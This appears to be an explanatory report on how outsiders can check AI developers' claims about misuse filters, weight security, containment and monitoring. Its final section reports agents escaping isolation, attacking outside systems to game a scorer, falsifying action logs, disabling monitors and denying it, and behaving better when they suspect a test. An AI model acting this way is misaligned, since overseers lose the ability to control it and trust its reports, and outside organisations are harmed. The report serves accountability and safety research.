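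The meaning of "false alarm" also varies. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals develop exploits every day. It aims to allow benign requests, such as debugging. A low-risk group falls between these and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of this group as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. A company that counted only blocked benign requests as false alarms would report a lower rate than one that also counted blocked low-risk requests. The card should therefore give a rate for each group.

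The choice of harmless questions matters for the same reason. Larch's filter blocked 2.6% of questions from a university biology course. It would probably block a much smaller share of all customer requests, because most have nothing to do with biology. Larch could use the overall rate to estimate how many customers would complain, but a biology lecturer deciding whether to buy the product would need the rate for biology questions.

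### What monitoring after release can count

After release, a developer can observe real attackers, who may be more patient than hired testers. But it can count only the misuse it detects. If Larch bans 40 accounts in a month for seeking help with pathogens, the true number of such accounts might be 45 or 4,000. If bans fell the next month, fewer people might be trying, or more might be escaping notice.

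A second source of information can help estimate the total number of dangerous accounts. Suppose the police and outside researchers, working independently of Larch, identify ten dangerous accounts, four of which Larch had already banned. This suggests that Larch catches about 40% of dangerous accounts, so if it has banned forty, there are about a hundred in total. The estimate assumes the two searches are independent, and if both mainly find careless people, the true total is higher. Four matches are also too few for a precise estimate, but the result would still show that Larch was missing many dangerous accounts.

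Monitoring can also change the safeguards a particular user faces. With Astra, OpenAI applies stricter refusals to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A red-teamer who has spent a week attacking the model might face these stricter refusals, and the test would then make the safeguards look stronger than they are for a criminal with a new account. OpenAI could prevent this by reporting separate results for flagged and unflagged accounts.

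### When a new model resists jailbreaks less well

In September 2026 OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the subjects of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), lost some of that resistance, so OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries. Mowshowitz thought the adjustment had partly solved the problem and praised OpenAI for reporting it plainly. Both GPT-6.2 models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

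A refusal boundary separates the requests a model answers from those it turns down. If OpenAI moves the boundary so that the models refuse more, a disguised request has to look more innocent to get through. That should stop some attacks, but it would do much less against a jailbreak that makes a model ignore the boundary. To judge the change, readers need the jailbreak results from before and after it, and the share of harmless requests the models refused each time.

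Anthropic also accepted more false alarms in exchange for safety when it released Opus 5.5 in September. It considered the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but it temporarily widened the safety margin because of the model's abilities and planned to reduce false alarms later. This is a reasonable decision for a company that is unsure how well its filter will work. However, part of the protection then comes from blocking harmless work, and customers will press the company to narrow the margin. If it does, the earlier test results will no longer apply.

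OpenAI's disclosure also makes its tests more believable, because the tests detected a decline and the company reported it. A developer whose tests have never produced a bad result may have excellent safeguards or weak tests, and readers cannot easily tell which.

### Whether the tested system is the one on sale

A misuse test can cover the model alone or the full system that customers use. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding agent and as an agent operating a computer, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The production safeguards therefore have to block more malicious requests than they would with a model that refused more. The results don't measure how often a customer could get malicious help, because those safeguards might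 block requests that the model accepts.

Anthropic states in its Opus 5 card that tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. But because it contrasts the tested model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, a reader might not know whether "safeguards" in a particular test means safety training alone or the classifiers as well. Listing the active safeguards beside each result would be clearer.

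Test results also depend on which product is tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than through the API without those instructions. An attacker can choose the API, so a result from the chat site alone would be too favourable.

Different products may also run different versions of a model with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to an earlier card, explains that ChatGPT was getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work would keep the July version. OpenAI labels the versions by month, which lets readers match each result to a product. Filters also change, sometimes without a new model. Anthropic warns that it may adjust Fable 5's classifiers in response to feedback, so developers should also report the filter version and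 test date with each result.

Some customers use the model with fewer safeguards. Security professionals can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1 instead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1's abilities in Claude Security, which is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. A jailbreak result for Fable 5.1 does not apply to these uses. OpenAI similarly notes that some of Astra's results on building exploits reflect the access it gives defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, not the default settings.

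Even a small gap in a filter's coverage can account for most of the failures. Suppose 97% of dangerous requests to Larch's model go through products with the filter, where 1% succeed. The other 3% go through a version that a cloud company resells without the filter, where 38% succeed. About 2.1% of all dangerous requests then succeed, and more than half of those go through the resold version. The overall rate will rise if attackers learn about the gap and switch to that version. No test of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters could have shown that they were off for its contractors' chats.

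### What a reported result supports

Larch and Pell can fairly claim that none of their thirty biology graduates got more than three usable answers in forty hours with the filter on. If real attackers resemble those graduates and spend the same amount of time, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than about one in ten would get more than three. The result does not cover people who share jailbreaks, customers of the resold version or Larch's next model.

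The test also does not cover the six months in Larch's goal. Someone who worked full time for six months would spend about 1,000 hours on the attack, twenty-five times as long as the graduates. Larch could record how many answers each graduate had after ten, twenty, thirty and forty hours. If the totals stopped rising after ten hours, Larch would have some reason to think that more time would not help much. If they were still rising at forty, that would be evidence that Larch had not met its goal, even though nobody had passed the limit yet. Either way, Larch needs an argument for what the test shows about the goal, as supporters of a full safety case say. But critics can judge that argument only if Larch publishes the result and the test conditions.

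A single graduate with four usable answers would have shown that Larch had missed its goal, but no number of tests without such a result can prove that every possible attacker would fail. Larch could make the goal easier to test by promising that no more than one in a hundred such attackers will get more than three answers in forty hours. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would have to test about 300 graduates and find that none exceeded the limit. At $50 an hour, their 12,000 hours of work would cost $600,000, a little over half of what Larch paid Pell.

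## Whether outsiders can check security claims

Anyone with an account can try to get past Larch's biology filter, but attacking the servers that hold Larch's weights without Larch's permission is a crime. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company's defences against theft mainly from what the company, its hired testers and its regulator reveal.

### What a thief would get

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes all its misuse safeguards. For example, jailbreak results for Claude Fable 5 would not apply to a stolen copy. Fable 5's extra safeguards are separate from its weights, which Anthropic also uses for Claude Mythos 5, and the thief could train away any remaining refusals.

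Running a stolen model costs little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that a leading model cost less than half a cent to run per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about $7 per million words. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

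A company can't undo a model leak the way it can fix a jailbreak, because it can't take back a file that someone has copied. RAND cites press reports of leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and considers at least one of them, and perhaps both, among the best models at the time.

Outsiders can test defences against one kind of copying, distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Axios reported that Fable 5 routes certain distillation requests to a weaker model. A researcher with an account could check how reliably it does so. But distillation produces only an imitation, and a good defence against it would not stop someone from copying the weights themselves.

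### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice the theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. According to RAND, most such intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

The absence of a known theft is fairly good evidence that no hacker has stolen a model's weights to post them online, but very poor evidence that no state has stolen them. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a state would steal Larch's weights last year, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have been discovered by now. A year without news of a theft lowers the estimated chance that one happened only from 20% to about 17%. If the likely thief were instead a hacker who would probably post the weights online,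 with a 90% chance of discovery, a year without news would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then described five security levels, each defined by which attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples | Outside checks and standards that RAND adds |
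|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | None; internal reviews only |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | External reviews; bug bounties |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups; disgruntled staff; industrial spies | An elite outside team that can read the designs and code |
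| SL4 | Leading cyber powers on standard operations | State-sponsored groups; intelligence agencies | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies; FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services |
| SL5 | The top cyber powers on their highest priorities | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

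Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also wants more independent layers of defence against more capable attackers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Larch could encrypt its weights perfectly in its data centre and still lose them from a forgotten copy on an engineer's laptop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common. The speaker had to estimate the companies' security levels because none had stated them publicly.

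RAND describes its levels as a guide rather than a complete standard, so no company can get a certificate for reaching SL3. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even an expert with full access would therefore find it hard to assess a company's claim that its security can withstand attacks by states.

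In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres.

All five levels concern only the weights, so a company's claim to meet SL3 doesn't cover its training methods. A rival who learned those methods could build a similar model without stealing the weights. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, has its own five levels and points out that some of this knowledge can leak in a brief conversation.

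### What the EU Code requires

Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their security should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

Under the Code, a company should plan for an outside group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. It most resembles the criminal syndicates at SL3.

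"Insiders" include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, if they have access to sensitive resources. The term also covers accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company. The Code sets no budget or skill level for insiders, and it names no state attacker. A company that doesn't expect a state to target it could leave state attackers out, though it would have to defend that judgement to the AI Office.

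Measure 6.2 requires the company to put in place measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix pairs each objective with at least one specific measure, in five groups:

- **General security**, such as multi-factor login, email filtering and prompt software updates.
- **Protection of unreleased weights**, such as a register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unapproved device, and encryption.
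- **Safer ways of using the weights**, such as limits on how much data can leave a system and a check every six months on who has access.
- **Protection from insiders**, such as background checks and isolated environments for models.
- **Assurance**, such as red-teaming, bug bounties and tests of employees' integrity.

Limits on the rate of outgoing data are meant to slow theft, and they rely on the large size of model weights. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about 23 days at one megabyte per second, but only 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

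A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix lists keeping encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip, but Larch could keep them in a separate locked device. It could also phase in the measures as its models become more capable. These options are sensible because a fixed list would soon go out of date, but they mean an outsider can't check compliance by going through the appendix item by item.

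Measure 7.3, point 3, requires the company's Model Report to describe its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. The company must also explain how closely the measures match relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report, and justify each replacement measure. The AI Office can therefore follow the company's reasoning from the attackers it expects to the defences it chose, while the public may get only a high-level description.

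The Code's assurance rules call for regular independent security reviews when a company's own expertise is inadequate. But the company initially decides whether its expertise is adequate, and overconfident companies are the most likely to get this wrong.

The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. They also stop applying to a model once the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them.

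### What companies have claimed

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the security claims of four companies in August 2025. It considered SL3 the right level for their models at the time, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

| Company | Attackers it claimed to withstand | The critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Most attackers", including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not some insiders | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious |
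| OpenAI | None named; it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Those at SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | "A motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

The critic did not assess Meta's security separately, though he thought companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing" on safety. Theft of model weights had mattered less for Meta because it had published those of its leading Llama models.

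How much a developer claims is a poor guide to how good its security is. xAI claimed more than Google DeepMind did, although Google has defended itself against serious hackers for far longer. On the day xAI made its claim, there were reports that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. That mistake did not involve the weights, but it made the claim somewhat less credible. Google DeepMind's claim was more useful because a reader could look up what SL2 means and see that it does not cover insiders.

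OpenAI has since disclosed that it encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra. Encryption keeps someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer from reading the weights. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may still be able to read them. Confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the data even while the server uses it, would help reduce this risk. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, though it was not ready for commercial use in 2024.

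Anthropic's goals have changed more. In 2025 it was the only one of the four that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and it planned to do so by the time its models could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, citing RAND's judgement on SL5 as one example of why a single company might be unable to meet its highest standards. It moved its security plans into a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. In November it announced that it had met its revised threshold for speeding up AI research. The old and new thresholds measure progress differently, but by then Anthropic was close to the point at which it had once planned to be secure against states.

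One of the roadmap's goals was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched them, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic can easily show that it started a project, but starting one is no evidence that Anthropic's security would stop a thief.

The company's current standard for known chemical and biological weapons covers theft by individuals and small teams. Because the standard is about the likelihood of a catastrophe, it focuses on the harm that matters but is harder to test than the 2025 list of attackers.

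### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic introduced that list with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, Anthropic described the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The list covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who were not specifically targeting Anthropic.

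About eight days before the launch, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from its security standard, meaning anyone who had or could request access to "systems that process model weights". Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard still covered employees who neither had such access nor could request it.

Anthropic's first reason was that the few employees who could steal the weights added little risk. It argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. The second reason was that, for models that could automate AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model itself inside the company.

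The weapons argument works if an insider keeps the stolen model, but it is much weaker if the insider sells or publishes it. Many people would then have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that as it could a jailbreak. The AI Lab Watch critic also pointed out that many attackers can hack an insider's account. If Larch cannot stop its own engineer from copying the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal who has stolen that engineer's login.

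The critic presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard. The timing supports this, but the public evidence does not settle it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company began implementing the standard before any of its models required it.

The wording caused another dispute. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate spies, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres and their executives could order staff to copy the weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments. Another Anthropic employee replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope, because "insider" included people at the cloud companies.

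Habryka thought Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He said he had understood the exclusion to mean people with that access. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to "systems" instead.

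Habryka considered such a theft unlikely, and it probably was. But the two sides could have agreed on every fact about Anthropic's security and still disagreed about whether it met the goal. A company could prevent this kind of dispute by publishing how many people its exclusion covers and who they work for.

### What outside evidence can show

Certificates are the easiest evidence to obtain. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation finds and manages its security risks. A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, and the fuller "Type II" version covers how well they worked over several months. Both help to rule out carelessness, so they are mainly evidence of protection against opportunistic attackers. Anthropic listed SOC 2 under its ASL-2 standard, which was meant to stop most such attackers. A company also chooses which systems its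 certificate covers, so Larch could have a valid certificate for its customer database that did not extend to the servers holding the weights.

In the Code, bug bounties cover the systems that the public can reach over the internet. They help test defenses against outside hackers, both amateur and professional, but not against a bribed employee or a state that would rather keep a flaw secret than report it for a reward.

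In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in, and the result is evidence of how well the defenses would hold up against attackers with similar skill, time and access. Four testers working for three weeks put in twelve person-weeks, while the Code's ten professionals would put in about 170 over four months. If the testers succeed, the company has a serious problem, but if they fail, the stronger group might still succeed. Testers can make up part of the difference if the company shows them its designs and code, as RAND recommends at SL3. They can test the insider threat only if they also start with an employee's access.

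The market price of a software flaw also doesn't tell a company how much an attack would cost a state. States reuse their tools, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 may cost a state very little.

An independent security review can cover attackers that a break-in test misses. Reviewers can compare the register of weights with what is on the servers, count the people with access and read the logs, so a review is the best outside evidence about insiders and forgotten copies. The same is true for skilled criminals if the reviewers examine the whole route to the weights. Even the best review gives only limited assurance about states, because reviewers may not know their methods.

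A breach disclosure shows that a company's defenses failed against a particular attacker. It can disprove a security claim, but a company with few disclosures may just be bad at detecting intruders. METR's report of two attacks on its own systems, for example, reveals mistakes but also suggests that its monitoring works to some extent. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a company has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, but it does not have to tell the public.

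### A security entry for a model card

Here is what Larch might publish after a test by Tarn, an invented security firm.

| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Security Goal | Ten professional hackers with four months, €1 million and no inside help cannot copy the weights of Model 4.1. Neither can any single person who works for us or our cloud partner. |
| Not covered | States that target us specifically; two or more insiders working together; theft of our training methods. |
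| Copies | We keep the weights at two sites, and our cloud partner keeps them at one. There are none on laptops. |
| Access | 31 of our staff and six of our partner's can use systems that run the weights. Copying the weights requires a second person's approval. |
| Protections | Encryption, limits on outgoing data, background checks and alerts. We replaced one measure in the Code's Appendix 4 and have explained why to the AI Office. |
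| Outside test | Eight Tarn testers worked for ten weeks from June to August 2026. They read our designs and code, and tried to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. |
| Result | From outside, they did not reach the file. Starting with one engineer's account, they copied it in nine days without a second approval. |
| Response | We have fixed the flaw. Tarn will repeat the insider test by January 2027. |
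| Certificate | SOC 2 Type II, for our app and customer data only. |
| Known breaches | One since January 2025, of a staff email account. We found no sign that anyone reached the weights, and our access logs cover the whole period. |
| Conclusion | The test supports our goal for outside attackers. We missed our goal for insiders and have not yet shown that the repair works. |

A reader can see that Tarn spent 80 working weeks on the attack, about half as many as the goal specifies for attackers, though access to the code saved the testers some time. A critic might ask whether 37 people need access. The entry also avoids the dispute over Anthropic's insiders by counting the cloud partner's staff and including them in the goal.

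A thief would learn very little from what Larch discloses. Larch does not name the people with access, locate the sites, identify its security products or reveal what triggers an alert. It fixed the flaw that Tarn found before describing it, and describes it only in general terms. Larch admits that its goal does not cover attacks by states, but this would not help an intelligence agency, which would assess Larch's defences for itself.

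The public still has to trust Larch and Tarn about what happened inside the company. The AI Office could ask for Tarn's full report and compare it with the entry. Larch's engineers would also know if someone kept a copy of the weights on a laptop, and they could contradict a precise public statement more easily than a vague one.

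## Whether claims about containing and monitoring models held up

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Outsiders may not attack OpenAI's servers to test its defences, but readers can use this incident and several others to compare what developers had published about containment and monitoring with what happened.

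### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's main written commitment, in its *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards during development only once a model reached the Critical threshold. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, neither of which OpenAI had publicly rated as Critical. California's lawsuit alleges that the company had also given broader assurances.

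For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

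The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A monitor that reads transcripts can miss an action if the model has changed the record, so a company that claims to monitor everything also needs to show that its models cannot edit what the monitor reads.

OpenAI had some warning before the agents attacked Hugging Face. An internal service that the agents used to pass messages became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the company began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 8 July, the agents used the same service to set up the main message board for the attack, which began on 11 July. METR did not examine why OpenAI's response failed to prevent this, because the company's own investigation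 was outside METR's scope. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July.

METR's report is much better evidence than a company's account alone, but it has limits. OpenAI set the dates that METR could study, could redact non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" to analyse it. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts after METR pointed out gaps.

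The Decoder reported that METR wants deeper access in future investigations, so that its investigators can run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### OpenAI's new time limits and their first test

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools. It also paused some training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its research systems.

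The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This gives a company a reason to monitor less, so readers need to know what share of activity the monitoring covers.

OpenAI also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. If they didn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

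On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If OpenAI rated this as a likely breach of a critical boundary, which seems reasonable for an unauthorised internet connection, the alert was on time but staff stopped the job about two hours late. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

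Readers can make this judgement only because OpenAI published both the limits and the times.

### The incidents Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

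Anthropic's account cites no earlier public claim about how well it had isolated these tests. However, Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This was false, but neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew it. They could have found out by checking the connections before the tests began.

The search found the three incidents in only a day, but the earliest had happened in April, about three months earlier. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Without the search, the public might never have learned of the incidents.

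The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. In reruns of Mythos 5 since July, starting from points in the original transcript but with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

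The July account also presented it as somewhat reassuring that Anthropic's newest model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. In most of the later reruns, the same model kept attacking, so the earlier result may have been luck.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its system cards had described milder examples, such as Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a business test, so careful readers could have known about the tendency but not how far a model would take it.

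Anthropic's July claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks mostly held up. Anthropic later tested this and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and the safeguards for its autonomous coding mode would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring had suggested that access to such reasoning would make monitors much more effective.

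Anthropic has since added live monitoring, stricter requirements for outside partners and tests that resemble the incidents. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

Outside testers also need good containment, as a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. In July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access for a cyber test. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

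### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring twice during internal coding tasks. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed a safety monitor, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of the agents later denied what it had done.

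OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and strengthened its protections. It did not count either case among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But the company could not fully explain the cases, so it is hard to know whether the stronger protections addressed the cause.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and that its monitors looked for attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitor that the Astra agent removed was part of that system, the requirement failed during the kind of work it covered. A company should therefore report whether a monitored model can change its monitor's settings, as well as how much of the model's work the monitor covers.

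### Which of OpenAI's November statements can be checked

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse across accounts.

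The most precise statement is about a system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. An auditor with access could check this and several other statements:

| OpenAI's statement | How an auditor could check it | What the check would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of a decision | Order stops at random times and record the longest delay | How long staff take to decide |
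| Output also stops if Control Room fails | Switch it off during a test job | Whether every job is connected to it |
| Frontier models train without live internet access | Try to reach an outside address from a sample of jobs | Weaknesses that the auditor did not test |
| Monitors cover all activity by frontier research models | Compare the list of jobs with the monitors' records | Whether the monitors recognise misconduct |
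| Work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet | Stage a harmless connection without warning the staff | How often monitors miss a disguised connection |
| Models pass a safety review before each new stage | Read the dated reviews | Whether the standard was high enough |

Most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the job, so the 35-second limit alone would have made little difference. The automatic pause matters more because the whole process would take less than 16 minutes if monitors again took 15 minutes to detect a connection and the system then stopped the job within 35 seconds.

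Control Room covers research jobs, but OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring during internal coding work. Models doing that work can have wider access, and OpenAI relies less on isolating them, so a published stopping time for internal coding would also be valuable.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not claim its isolation is impossible to breach. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. Readers would learn more if OpenAI also published how often the models succeed.

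### What a low rate means when a model suspects a test

Anthropic reported that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security published these figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

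Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose the same percentage applied to Anthropic's sandbox tests. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, its rate of breaking the rules in real use might also be about 3.1%. But if it never broke the rules when it suspected a test, all its violations came from the other 4% of scenarios, and it broke the rules in about 78% of those. The two figures come from different tests, so this range is only an illustration, but it shows that the 3.1% alone is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

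Anthropic examines the model's internal activity to try to measure how suspecting a test affects its behaviour. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

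*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that the test is a simulation. That seems right, because a model can also mistake real use for a simulation. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence if the model knew that someone was watching.

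Anthropic encourages Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and reruns real incidents with altered evidence, as it did with Mythos 5. OpenAI replays records of its staff's coding work so that a test looks more like an ordinary task. These methods help, but they do not establish why a newer model behaves better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether later models had improved through training or had noticed the tests.

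Monitoring is a backup if these tests mislead, but it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing down its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot see steps that the model does not write down.

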